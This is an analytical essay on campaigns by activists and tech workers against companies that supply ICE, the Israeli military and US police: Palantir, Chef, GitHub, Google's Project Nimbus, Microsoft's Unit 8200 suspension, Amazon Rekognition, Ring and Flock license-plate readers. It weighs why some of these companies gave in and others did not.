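Palantir's software was the most directly involved in arrests. The *Purge Palantir Fact Sheet* (2026), from AFSC, a Quaker organization that campaigns against the company, describes a case management system that lets every ICE agent search a person's immigration history, employment, location data and family relationships. Another Palantir tool, FALCON, lets agents look people up in the field. During the family separations, ICE used Palantir's system to arrest hundreds of people who came to ask about children who had crossed the border alone.

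Amazon's government cloud, which rents out computing power, hosts many of the databases that ICE and other immigration agencies use, according to AFSC research quoted in Boycott Citizens' *ICE Boycott List 2026* (2026). GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary whose product helps programmers store and track changes to code, sold ICE a license worth less than $200,000. Chef, whose software automatically sets up and maintains large numbers of servers, had a one-year ICE contract worth $95,500, according to Business Insider's *IT automation startup Chef says it will not renew its contract*.

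Mijente, a Latino rights organization, led the campaign against these contracts under the name #NoTechForICE. In October 2018, it and two other immigrant rights groups released a report on ICE's suppliers that singled out Amazon and Palantir (Corbett, 2018, *Tech Companies Are Profiting Off ICE Deportations, Report Shows*). On its website, #NoTechForICE, the campaign called on every technology company working with ICE to stop immediately, and argued that the agency's hundreds of contractors could halt its operations. They could if most of them left together, but an agency with that many contractors can usually cope with losing one.

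### A bookstore, a pledge and a boycott

Early on, protesters took a letter from 14 activist groups to Palantir's offices. No Palantir employees joined them, according to BuzzFeed News' *Activists Are Asking Palantir’s CEO To Cancel The Company’s Contract With ICE*. Mijente later led activists and tech workers to the company's New York office, where they called on it to stop supporting raids, deportations and detentions, HSToday reports.

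The largest mass arrest came on 11 August 2019, when Jewish groups occupied an Amazon bookstore in Manhattan on Tisha B'Av, a day of mourning for the destruction of the temples in Jerusalem. The protesters objected to Amazon's cloud contracts with ICE and Palantir. Organizers told Gizmodo that about 1,000 people took part. Police arrested 44, according to Fox Business' *Amazon protesters take over New York store in anti-ICE rally*.

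The sit-in drew national coverage but had little effect on the business that the protesters objected to. Amazon could lose a Sunday evening's book sales without any effect on its cloud customers. An earlier hour-long occupation of another Manhattan store, during the fight over Amazon's Queens headquarters, had also done the company little harm. A musicians' boycott of Amazon, which had over 1,000 signatories when Fortune (2019) covered it that October, had the same weakness.

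Students targeted Palantir's supply of new engineers. #NoTechForICE's *Students vs ICE* counts more than 3,000 students at over 35 campuses who pledged not to work at Palantir while it worked for ICE. However, students who weren't going to apply gave up little by pledging, and Palantir needed to hire only a small fraction of the students on those campuses.

### Four days at Chef

In mid-September 2019 a #NoTechForICE activist tweeted about Chef's contract with ICE. GeekWire reports that Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, was surprised to learn that immigration authorities were using code he had written.

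Some of that code was in packages that Chef's customers downloaded from RubyGems, a public library of software. On Thursday 19 September, Vargo removed the packages' other owners and then withdrew the packages. Chef's software depended on them, so it began to fail on some customers' systems. In a notice headed *Chef Sugar*, Vargo wrote that he had a moral obligation to keep his code from "being used for evil" and offered to restore it if Chef canceled the contract.

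Chef recovered quickly. According to its hour-by-hour account (Chef, 2019), the company received the first report of failures at 7:30 that morning, identified the cause by 8:46 and republished several of the packages itself at 10:47. RubyGems asked for proof that Chef owned the code. Chef sent Vargo's employment dates and a signed agreement on inventions, and RubyGems ruled in its favor at nine that evening. The last package was back at 11:50 on Friday, a little over 28 hours after the first report.

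Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist, defended the contract on Thursday in an email to staff. In *Chef's Position on Customer Engagement in the Public and Private Sectors*, Crist (2019) called it a "principled decision" to work with government institutions whether or not he agreed with their policies, and said the contract's value had nothing to do with it. On Monday he reversed himself and said Chef would not renew its contracts with ICE and Customs and Border Protection when they expired over the next year. Chef would also give charities an amount equal to its 2019 revenue from the two agencies.

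Crist explained that political checks and balances had failed to correct the policy of separating families. That had already been true four days earlier, when he defended the contracts on principle. He also thanked employees who had pressed for the change and apologized for not taking a position when many of them recommended it. This was awkward to admit so soon after that defense, so it is good evidence that the staff influenced the decision. But they had been asking for a year, and the company acted only after the tweet and the outage.

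Chef had recovered Vargo's code three days before the decision, so losing it can't have forced the decision directly. The outage probably worked by showing customers that a single angry developer could break their systems. Chef said it was doing everything it could to prevent a repeat, but much of its business depended on open-source software, which outside programmers help to write and maintain. As GeekWire points out, this exposed the company to pressure from many more engineers than it employed. The publicity and the outage came in the same week, so nobody can tell which influenced Crist more.

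Vargo's method disrupted customers who had nothing to do with immigration enforcement, and Chef's chief technology officer, Corey Scobie, said it violated the standards of open-source development.

The concession was also smaller than the demand. Like Google with Maven, Chef served out its contracts instead of canceling them. Its promise covered only two contracts. Progress Software bought Chef in 2020, according to Flexera's *Chef Software to Progress Software*, and advertises the product to federal agencies. ICE also had alternatives. A procurement notice on GovContractFinder shows the agency renewing support for "RHEL and AAP", apparently Red Hat's operating system and its automation software, which competes with Chef. The notice doesn't prove that ICE replaced Chef with Red Hat, but losing Chef probably didn't slow deportations.

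### GitHub keeps a small contract

On 9 October 2019, two weeks after Chef's reversal, GitHub employees tried to get the same result by publishing a letter asking the company to cancel its ICE license. *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub's ICE Contract* (Bergen and Bass, 2019) reports that staff at Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, began circulating a letter of support.

In a message that GitHub (2019) posted that day, Nat Friedman, its chief executive, had already refused to cancel the sale, though he said he strongly disagreed with the family separations. GitHub would instead donate $500,000 to nonprofits helping immigrants, at least two and a half times the value of the license.

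The dispute continued after the donation. Managers scheduled a question-and-answer session for 11 October, then canceled it and blamed leaks by employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GitHub is trying to quell employee anger over its ICE contract* (2019). Friedman had said that GitHub could not see how ICE used the software. Two weeks later his chief operating officer, Erica Brescia, told staff that the software's users appeared to include the ICE division that detains and deports people. Employees also circulated a fact sheet saying that the sales team had actively pursued the renewal, and screenshots seemed to show salespeople celebrating a $56,000 upgrade with flag emojis.

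By mid-November, at least five employees had quit GitHub and at least four speakers had withdrawn from its annual conference (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *At least five employees quit GitHub over its contract with ICE*, 2019). Protesters set up a large cage at the conference. GitHub did not cancel its contract with ICE.

GitHub probably refused because dropping ICE would have set a precedent. Money can't explain the refusal, since GitHub was willing to give away more than the license brought in. Friedman wrote that GitHub followed the same policy on government customers as Microsoft, which had its own $19.4 million ICE contract, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *GitHub employees demand company cancel ICE contracts in open letter* (2019). If GitHub had dropped ICE on moral grounds, Microsoft's employees would have asked why their company had not.

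### Palantir's business grows

Palantir's immigration work expanded through the protests and after them:

| Date | Award | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Renewal of ICE's case management system | $49.9 million |
| September 2022 | The same system, for up to five years | $95.9 million, later raised to $159.4 million |
| February 2026 | Purchase agreement for the whole Department of Homeland Security, five years | Up to $1 billion |
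| May 2026 | One-year ICE order under that agreement | $86.3 million |

ICE (2019) justified the first of these midway through the campaign. The contract database HigherGov lists a single bid for the second. The department's agreement also received one offer, according to the federal procurement record (FPDS, 2026). That agreement lets agencies buy Palantir's products at agreed prices without a separate competition each time (SiliconANGLE, *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI*, 2026).

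The $1 billion is a ceiling, and the department committed no money when it signed. By late May it had committed $104.9 million, according to HigherGov (2026), most of it through the ICE order. That order is still very large by past standards, at 2.7 times the yearly average of the 2022 contract, even counting that contract's increase. However, it also pays for modernizing the deportation branch's systems. AFSC had counted just over $287 million in ICE contracts with Palantir from 2011 to early 2026.

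The tools have also become more specific. In 2025 ICE paid Palantir $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, which identifies people who have overstayed visas and tracks departures. The same year, Palantir designed ELITE, an app that shows ICE possible deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely the address is to be current. ICE has since agreed to pay LexisNexis millions of dollars for data that it wants to put into a Palantir system (Cox, 2026, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*). Each system that ICE moves to Palantir makes the company harder to replace. In October 2026 ICE cancelled a competition for a visa-screening system and gave the work to Palantir (Tang, 2026, *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*).

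Some Palantir employees have objected to the company's immigration work. According to a summary of WIRED's *DHS Opens a Billion-Dollar Tab With Palantir*, staff demanded information about the work in February 2026, and executives responded with messages and an updated internal wiki. The Department of Homeland Security signed its agreement with Palantir that same month.

### Why Chef gave in

Chef had only a small contract to give up and no parent company with a larger one. Continued protest was a greater risk because Chef relied on programmers it did not employ, who could harm its business. GitHub's contract was almost as small, but giving it up would have put pressure on its parent company, Microsoft, which had a larger one. GitHub's employees also never withdrew anything the company needed immediately. The five resignations were a warning, but they did not cause the kind of disruption Vargo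 had caused at Chef by stopping customers' software from working.

Dropping ICE would threaten Palantir's whole business, because other agencies would hesitate to depend on a supplier that had abandoned one of them over policy. By AFSC's count, the Pentagon alone had awarded Palantir more than $2.1 billion in contracts by February 2026. People who dislike such work can also avoid taking a job there, which leaves fewer employees who might protest.

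Amazon falls between GitHub and Palantir because it does little of its business with immigration agencies but sells cloud services to many other government customers. The protests never affected those services. In February 2026 demonstrators dumped ice on the grass at its Seattle headquarters to demand that it drop the immigration agencies as customers. The day before, Amazon's doorbell-camera company had met one of their three demands by ending a partnership with a police-technology firm, Truthout reports, but the cloud contracts stayed in place.

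Campaigners have done better in 2026 with companies outside the technology industry. *It's ICE or us* (Berlin, 2026) describes how Minnesota residents learned one January morning that a developer called Opus planned to lease ICE a warehouse for detaining immigrants. They flooded the company with calls, and by 11:30 its chief executive had told a state legislator that the deal was off. Berlin, who organizes such campaigns, thinks little-known suppliers are the easiest to move because they have no practice withstanding criticism. Chef fits that description. But a local developer loses far less by backing out of one lease than Palantir would by leaving its main market, so obscurity is probably only part of the reason Opus gave in.

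### Should elected governments decide?

Friedman argued in his message that policy should be decided under the rule of law by elected officials rather than by technology companies, which nobody elects. In his view, a company that objects to a policy should campaign, donate or support lawsuits, but should not "unplug technology services" from an agency. Crist had also made this argument at first, but Friedman's version was the fullest. Friedman added that ICE also fights human trafficking and child exploitation, and that Microsoft had never asked what customers wrote in Word.

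He had a point, because a few executives who could shut down any agency whose policies they disliked would hold a power that no voter had given them. But Chef's departure could not shut down ICE, which could buy similar software elsewhere. The argument is much stronger for Palantir, which ICE named in 2025 as the only company able to support ImmigrationOS, according to ExecutiveGov. Palantir is therefore both the protesters' most important target and the one whose sudden exit would interfere most with an elected government.

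But winning an election doesn't entitle a government to any particular company's services. Friedman's comparison with Microsoft Word applies only to general-purpose tools. Palantir built ELITE to find people to deport, so it can't claim not to know how the tool would be used.

Deferring to lawful government also assumes that someone is enforcing the law. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reported that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment for ELITE and that ICE let new employees use restricted information in it before they had passed background checks. Suppliers also try to influence what voters decide. Mollenkamp (2026), in *ICE’s Favorite Companies Pumped More Than $12 Million In Political Dollars*, found that Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, gave $1 million to a pro-Trump political committee in late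 2024 and about $1.9 million to largely Republican-aligned groups and campaigns over the next two years.

Friedman argued that canceling a license would not change immigration policy, and he was almost certainly right. His employees answered that GitHub had already had a "seat at the table" for over two years with little to show for it, which also seems right. Scobie and Brescia went further and suggested that better software might help immigrants. GeekWire provides some evidence for this, citing reporting that the border agency's software could not record separated relatives as connected, which made families harder to reunite. Raices, a Texas nonprofit that gives immigrants legal help, flatly rejected the idea that groups like it wanted ICE to have better technology. The arrests of relatives who came to ask about children show why, because the agency could also choose to use a database that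 can reunite families to find their members.

Campaigners are now pressing elected officials as well as suppliers. De-ICE Action Network's *De-ICE National Days of Action Toolkit* (2026), a guide to protests against companies that work with ICE, includes a petition to Bennie Thompson, the congressman expected to chair the House Homeland Security Committee from January 2027.

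## Israeli government cloud contracts at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, 2021–2026

Google and Amazon may have given up the option of dropping the Israeli government as a customer in 2021, when they won a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply it with cloud computing. Campaigners against ICE had assumed that technology companies could drop government customers. In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at two of its offices to demand that it leave the contract. Google fired 28 people the next day and kept the contract. Microsoft sold services to Israel's defense ministry separately. Its employees used similar tactics in 2025, and that September Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit.

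The employees object to Israel's conduct in the occupied West Bank and in Gaza, where war began after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Breese reports that Israeli military officials put the number killed in Gaza at about 70,000. Protesters call the war a genocide, which Israel denies, and say cloud companies are complicit.

### What Project Nimbus allows

The stated goal of Nimbus was to get government ministries to move their information systems onto the winning companies' servers, according to the foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft. Google and Amazon agreed to build data centers in Israel for this. The contract runs for an initial seven years and can be extended, according to a report by the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine that Transcend republished.

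Google has said for years that Nimbus is "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified work, or at military work related to weapons or intelligence. This wording describes the contract's purpose without ruling out such work, and it doesn't cover the many military uses of computing that have no direct connection to weapons or intelligence. Training materials leaked to The Intercept in 2022 showed that the defense ministry could use all of Google Cloud's AI tools, including face detection and object tracking. The Israeli government also required the country's leading arms makers to use the Nimbus clouds, according to a later Intercept report excerpted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. When asked how this fitted with the company's account, a Google spokesperson repeated the statement and added that the ministries had agreed to follow Google's terms of service.

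This assurance looks weak after an October 2025 investigation by the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, based on leaked documents. Under the contract, the companies may not restrict how Israeli agencies, security services and military units use the cloud, even if that use breaks the companies' terms of service. The documents also describe a secret warning system. If a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids the company from disclosing the order, the company must pay Israel a sum that signals the foreign country's dialing code, The Wire explains. For the United States (+1), that would be 1,000 shekels. If the company can't legally reveal even the country, it must pay 100,000 shekels, The Jerusalem Post reports. Google and Amazon deny evading any legal obligation.

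The evidence that Nimbus permits military use is therefore strong, but there is much less public evidence of what the military has done with Google's part of it. EFF, an American digital rights group, complains that Google has declined to clear up the conflicting accounts of the contract.

### The sit-ins of April 2024

Within months of the 2021 deal, hundreds of Google and Amazon workers signed an open letter calling on their employers to cut ties with the Israeli military. The campaign became known as No Tech for Apartheid and was backed by two advocacy groups, the Muslim-led MPower Change and Jewish Voice for Peace. After the sit-ins, No Tech for Apartheid (2024) said that it had not heard from a single executive in three years of organizing.

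On 16 April 2024, employees sat in at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, while others protested in Seattle. In Sunnyvale, supporters gathered on the floor where Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had his office. Protesters livestreamed the sit-ins, which lasted nearly ten hours. That evening police arrested nine people on trespassing charges, according to *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (Alba and Love, 2024).

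Google announced the 28 dismissals on Wednesday. It said employees had physically impeded their colleagues' work, kept them out of company facilities and refused several requests to leave. But No Tech for Apartheid said Google had used surveillance inside its offices to identify and fire people who took no direct part. One worker told Bloomberg that the protesters obstructed nobody and left as soon as they were asked to. That claim is hard to reconcile with nine arrests for trespassing, though it may be true of others among the 28.

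A Google spokesperson later told ESG Dive that the company had "carefully confirmed and reconfirmed" that everyone it fired was directly involved in disruption inside its buildings. But Alba and Love cite employees who said some of those fired had been outside. Security staff had scanned only some participants' badges, so it is unclear how Google identified the rest.

More dismissals and suspensions followed. On 29 April workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces employees' right to organize, that Google had unfairly fired about 50 people or placed them on leave. They wanted their jobs back. US law protects collective action over working conditions. In the complaint, quoted in Claims Journal, the workers argued that their protest was peaceful and "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". John Logan, a labor scholar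 at San Francisco State University, told Bloomberg that tech workers could argue that a say in how customers use their work is a working condition. The board would have to accept that argument and decide whether the sit-ins were as peaceful as the workers say.

The NLRB's docket page *Google, LLC* (2024) lists a New York case, filed the same day, alleging that the company retaliated against workers for collective action. In May 2026 the case was still open and the page listed no ruling. Even if the workers eventually win, a remedy years later would do little for a campaign that needed them inside the company in 2024.

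The sit-ins had a low disruption cost, in Luders's terms, because they inconvenienced people in two offices for a day but could not interrupt a cloud service. One of the fired workers said support for the campaign rose afterward, but Google did not reconsider.

Employees also disagreed among themselves. After the sit-ins, some posted pro-Palestinian views on Google's internal forums and others posted pro-Israeli ones, while other workers thought the subject shouldn't be discussed at work. Moderators locked some of the threads. Google had already made internal organizing harder after the revolt over Maven, and Nimbus remained difficult to discuss. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who later resigned, returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She told Breese that when she posted links to news articles containing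 the word "genocide", moderators deleted them for "aggressive language".

### Microsoft finds a breach

The Microsoft campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, took its name from the company's Azure cloud. Its members wanted Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military, and they disrupted Build, its annual conference for software developers, in 2024 and 2025. Because so much else happened in 2025, the order of events is important for judging what the protesters achieved:

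| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The Associated Press describes the Israeli military's use of Azure and AI |
| 15 May | Microsoft says it has found no evidence of harm or of a breach of its terms |
| 6 August | The Guardian reports that an Israeli unit keeps Palestinians' phone calls on Azure |
| 15 August | Microsoft announces an investigation by an outside law firm |
| Around 20 August | Protesters set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington |
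| Late August | Protesters occupy the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president |
| 25 September | Microsoft cuts off some services |

In its May statement, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged selling the ministry software, cloud storage and AI services. According to Fortune, this appeared to be the company's first public admission of its deep involvement in the war. Microsoft said it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm in response to employee and public concern. It also said it had given Israel limited emergency help to find hostages after the October attack, approving some requests and refusing others.

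The Guardian's August report was far more specific than the general charge that Microsoft was helping the war. It named Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence agency comparable to the US National Security Agency. According to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026), the unit had used Azure to collect, play back and analyze millions of Palestinian phone calls every day. If the report was true, the customer had broken Microsoft's standard terms, which forbid using its products for mass surveillance of civilians.

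Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that investigators had examined Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, without opening the customer's files. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but kept it as a customer and continued its own cybersecurity work for Israel.

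By then a dozen employees had lost their jobs or been arrested over the protests, according to The New Arab. Hossam Nasr, one of the organizers, told The Verge that "the vast majority of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military remains intact". The group had asked Microsoft for a complete break and won a concession that affected one unit.

### Why Microsoft acted and Google did not

Tactics don't explain the difference. Both groups held sit-ins on company property, and in both cases the company fired employees and police arrested protesters. Neither group could stop the cloud services themselves. If anything, Google's employees had been campaigning for longer.

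The Guardian's report almost certainly caused Microsoft's investigation. Microsoft had looked into its employees' concerns in the spring and cleared itself, but it reopened the matter nine days after the newspaper published precise allegations. No Azure for Apartheid pointed out that Microsoft had acted less than a month after the sit-in in Smith's office, but Microsoft had hired the law firm before the encampment or the sit-in began, so neither can have caused the investigation. Smith thanked the Guardian in his message and didn't mention the protests. His silence means little, since few executives would credit people who had just occupied their office, but the timing supports his account.

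The protests may still have affected what Microsoft did with the findings. Smith addressed his message to employees and acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject, which he had already discussed at a staff meeting. If employees had shown no interest, Microsoft could have let the investigation drag on or ended it with a private warning to the customer. EFF, which had itself written to Microsoft, credits worker organizing along with journalism and outside pressure. That seems fair as long as journalism gets the most credit. The protesters had lacked a specific violation that Microsoft could check against its own records, and reporters supplied one. Polaroid, too, left South Africa only after a newspaper had proof that a rule had been broken.

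However, Google also faced damaging reports about Nimbus, from the Intercept, Time and the Guardian between 2022 and 2025, and changed nothing. The most important difference between Google and Microsoft is probably in their contracts. Microsoft described its relationship with the ministry as a standard commercial one, governed by the same terms as any other customer's, so a proven breach gave it both a reason and the right to suspend service. Under the leaked Nimbus terms, Google would have no right to suspend service even if it found the same breach. It would have to break its contract with a government, and would face the consequences alone unless Amazon did the same.

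This also made the concessions very different in size. Microsoft could disable a few subscriptions, satisfy some of its critics and keep selling to the ministry, whereas No Tech for Apartheid was asking Google to abandon the whole contract. To end its work on Maven, Google had only needed to let the contract expire, but in April 2024 Nimbus still had about four years left in its first term.

The contract does not excuse all of Google's conduct, since Google chose to sign it. Under the reported terms, Google could still have met the protesters, opened a review or promised not to extend the deal. No Tech for Apartheid cites Time's reporting that Google built custom tools for the defense ministry and took on more work for it after the war began. If that reporting is correct, Google was doing more than staying in an agreement it could not leave.

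There is less evidence that investors made the difference. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, lists shareholders with employees and the public among those who had raised concerns, and Davies and Abraham mention that shareholders demanded more openness about the military business. But Smith didn't suggest in September 2025 that investors had influenced the decision. The location of the data may have mattered more. Unit 8200's recordings were in the Netherlands, where Microsoft had to worry about European law and protesters had targeted one of its European data centers, whereas Google and Amazon built the Nimbus data centers in Israel. Smith didn't give this as a reason either, so it is a guess.

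### Where the recordings went

Microsoft's decision probably did little to stop the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report in August, according to a later Guardian article excerpted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft disabled the storage about seven weeks after the report. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, and Microsoft's summary mentions the reports of a move to a competitor.

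That substitution would be especially awkward for the protesters, because pressure on Microsoft may have pushed the recordings toward a company they have even less chance of influencing. Palantir replaced Google on Maven because it wanted the work, whereas Amazon, if the leaked documents are accurate, is not allowed to refuse this work.

Losing the AI services may have inconvenienced the unit more than losing the storage, but outsiders can't tell, because Microsoft has never said exactly which services it disabled. For the same reason, it is hard to check whether the concession has lasted. The June 2026 summary says the findings are unchanged and doesn't mention restoring any services, but it calls the decision a suspension and says the ministry had an opportunity to show that its use had been within the rules.

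Microsoft also announced new procedures in that summary. It will examine national security contracts more closely before signing them, review sensitive projects when circumstances change, and reassess how it manages employees who hold foreign security clearances. Employees can now report concerns about the use of its technology anonymously. The reassessment responds to a problem the investigation had found. Sources told Davies and Abraham that some staff in Tel Aviv had felt torn between their duty to Microsoft and their support for the Israeli military. In May 2026 the company had said that the head of its Israeli business was leaving, which local media connected to violations of its ethics code.

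These changes could prevent some future contracts and are more than Google has offered, but they fall well short of what critics wanted. In October 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to serious abuses by the Israeli military and government. Microsoft still sells the ministry cloud and AI services. The Decoder notes that the investigation did not examine the military's data, so Microsoft has not confirmed the extent of the surveillance it hosted.

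No Azure for Apartheid protested at Build for a third year in June 2026. *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID* (2026), a campaign account published by The Arab Daily News, described the protest as taking place "on land, sea, and air". In August, KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that the organizers of the Redmond encampment were making the same demand as the year before.

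### Amazon's turn

Amazon had drawn less attention than Google, its partner in Nimbus, until November 2026, when Davies and Abraham published another investigation in the Guardian. They reported that early in the war the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data center near Tel Aviv to use Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the military reportedly used the software to look for hostages and suspected militants. The military would not comment on its contracts. In *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool*, written for the pro-Israel media monitor HonestReporting, Truzman (2026) objects that the newspaper did not explain what the software can and can't do.

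Amazon replied that it respected customers' privacy and had no "visibility" into what they run in its cloud. Microsoft had said something similar in May 2025 about software on customers' own servers. Four months later, without looking at any customer's data, it found evidence in its own billing records and emails that a customer had breached its terms. Amazon presumably keeps such records too, but it has less reason to search them because it could not act on a breach under the Nimbus terms.

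Amazon employees responded with a petition. A group called Amazon Worker Intifada is asking the company to investigate and to stop selling facial recognition to Israel (Saunders, 2026, *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*). These demands are narrower than a demand to leave Nimbus, and closer to what Microsoft was willing to do.

The clearest recent change at Google is its reversal on gagging former staff, which an executive announced to British employees in early November, after Liguori had spoken publicly about Nimbus. In June, many graduating students walked out of a speech by Pichai, according to Israelnetz's *Google und Israel* (2026), a German report on the company's ties with Israel. Google still holds the Nimbus contract, whose first seven years end in about 2028. Google and Amazon could then let it expire, unless Israel alone can decide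 to extend it.

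## Facial recognition, doorbell cameras and license-plate readers, 2018–2026

Americans campaigned to keep Amazon's Rekognition software away from their police years before the Israeli military reportedly used it on photographs of Palestinians. Amazon refused their demand for two years, then paused police use in June 2020. A later campaign against the roadside cameras of Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, mostly pressured the local governments that bought them. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, counts 284 local governments that canceled contracts for such cameras between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026.

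### Amazon's pause on facial recognition

Amazon's Rekognition software can compare a face in one picture with a large collection of faces and return likely matches, each with a confidence score. Police might use it to compare a still from a security camera with a file of mugshots. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published records showing that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police. A month later, the Amazon employees who asked the company to cut ties with ICE also asked it to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement.

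The critics' best evidence was about errors. That July the ACLU used Rekognition to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80 percent, which the company considered too low for police work, but a police department could have left it there too. In January 2019 the researchers Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published a test of how well Rekognition guesses a person's gender. It was wrong about 31 percent of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from matching faces, so this isn't an error rate for police searches, but it gave people good reason to ask for one. Amazon kept selling the software, and its shareholders overwhelmingly voted down a proposal to restrict sales to governments.

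On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software. A Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd 16 days earlier, and there were huge protests against police violence across the country. Amazon said only that it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules. Two years of research, petitions and shareholder votes had not persuaded the company to act, so the protests almost certainly determined the timing. But the protesters were not asking Amazon for anything, and the demand it could meet came from the earlier campaign.

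Congress passed no such rules, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause with no end date. The pause covered police but not other customers, such as foreign militaries. Like Google's promise not to build AI weapons, it was only a company policy. Few police departments were known to be using Rekognition before the pause, so Amazon gave up little business. Police could still buy facial recognition from specialist companies such as Clearview AI and NEC, so the pause probably kept the technology from very few departments.

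### Ring's canceled partnership

Amazon also owns Ring, which makes doorbell cameras. In October 2025, Ring and Flock announced a plan to let police who used Flock's software ask Ring owners to share footage voluntarily. In February 2026, Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for a different feature, which used cameras across a neighborhood to find a lost dog. Many viewers wondered whether the cameras would be used to find people.

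Within days the companies called off their partnership. Ring said connecting the two services would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", according to the Associated Press's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026). The connection had never gone live, so Flock had received no videos from Ring's customers. Flock called the decision mutual. Its spokesperson told Fortune that Flock had nothing to do with the advertisement and hadn't known it was coming (Gioino, 2026, *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*).

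The official reason may be true, but it doesn't explain why the companies canceled that week. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) credited both his oversight and the public backlash. The backlash is the better explanation, because Markey had been writing to Amazon about Ring since 2019 without stopping such partnerships. Canceling was also easy because nobody was using the product yet. Ring kept Familiar Faces, a feature that recognizes people at the door, although Markey had asked Amazon to drop it that same week.

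### How a town's cameras join a national network

A license-plate reader photographs the back of each passing car and records its plate, the time and the place. Flock's cameras also record features such as make, model and color, so police can search for a car without knowing its plate. The software alerts officers when a plate matches one on a watch list, such as a list of stolen cars. Police can also search past records to see where a car has been.

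License-plate readers existed before Flock, but Flock made it easy for police departments to search one another's cameras. *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, an ACLU analysis (Stanley, 2026), reports that three-quarters of Flock's police customers take part in its National Lookup network. According to TechSpot, one Texas department searched more than 103,000 devices during a single homicide investigation. A town that joins the network with a dozen cameras can search those of other towns, and distant police departments can search its records of residents' movements.

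This caused alarm as the second Trump administration stepped up deportations. Flock says it has no contract with ICE, but audits of its search logs found that local officers had entered "ICE" or "immigration" as the reason for searches, apparently on behalf of federal agents. In August 2025 the company admitted to a pilot program with Customs and Border Protection, after its chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied having federal contracts. It later said that this program and another with Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, had ended.

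Santa Cruz, California, shows how little control a city could have over its license-plate data. State law forbids California cities to share this data with federal or out-of-state agencies, but the city learned that its data had been open to Flock's national network without officials' knowledge. Flock added filters to block searches that mentioned immigration, and later required officers to choose a type of offense from a menu. Council member Susie O'Hara pointed out that an officer could choose a more "palatable" offense, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). In January 2026, the council voted to end the city's contract with Flock.

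People also worried about uses of the network unrelated to immigration. Texas deputies used it to look for a woman who had had an abortion. A Washington Post investigation in August 2026 found more than 50 law enforcement officers who had been accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing plate readers, some to follow former partners. Police in Kentucky arrested an officer that month on suspicion of tracking his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times (ABC News, 2026, *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse*). Stories like these reached people who did not object to deportations. Opponents came to include the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation into Flock, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, who promised legislation against it.

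### From a map to a council vote

The campaign began by showing people where the cameras were. Will Freeman, an activist in Colorado, runs DeFlock, a website where volunteers map license-plate readers. The site listed about 76,000 in February 2026 and more than 135,000 by September, four-fifths of them made by Flock. Much of that growth may come from volunteers finding older cameras, so it doesn't measure how fast police were installing new ones. Campaigners mainly use the map locally. Matthew Guariglia of the digital rights group EFF thinks Flock drew more anger than its competitors partly because its cameras are easy to spot once people know what they look like.

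Public records can show residents who is searching the data, which a map can't. Sam Aly, a resident of Pflugerville, Texas, filed a request under the state's public information law and found that hundreds of outside law enforcement agencies had run 1.6 million searches, as Petrovich (2026) reports in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*. The city council voted unanimously on 25 August 2026 to end the Flock contract. The city manager had already ordered staff to cover the camera lenses.

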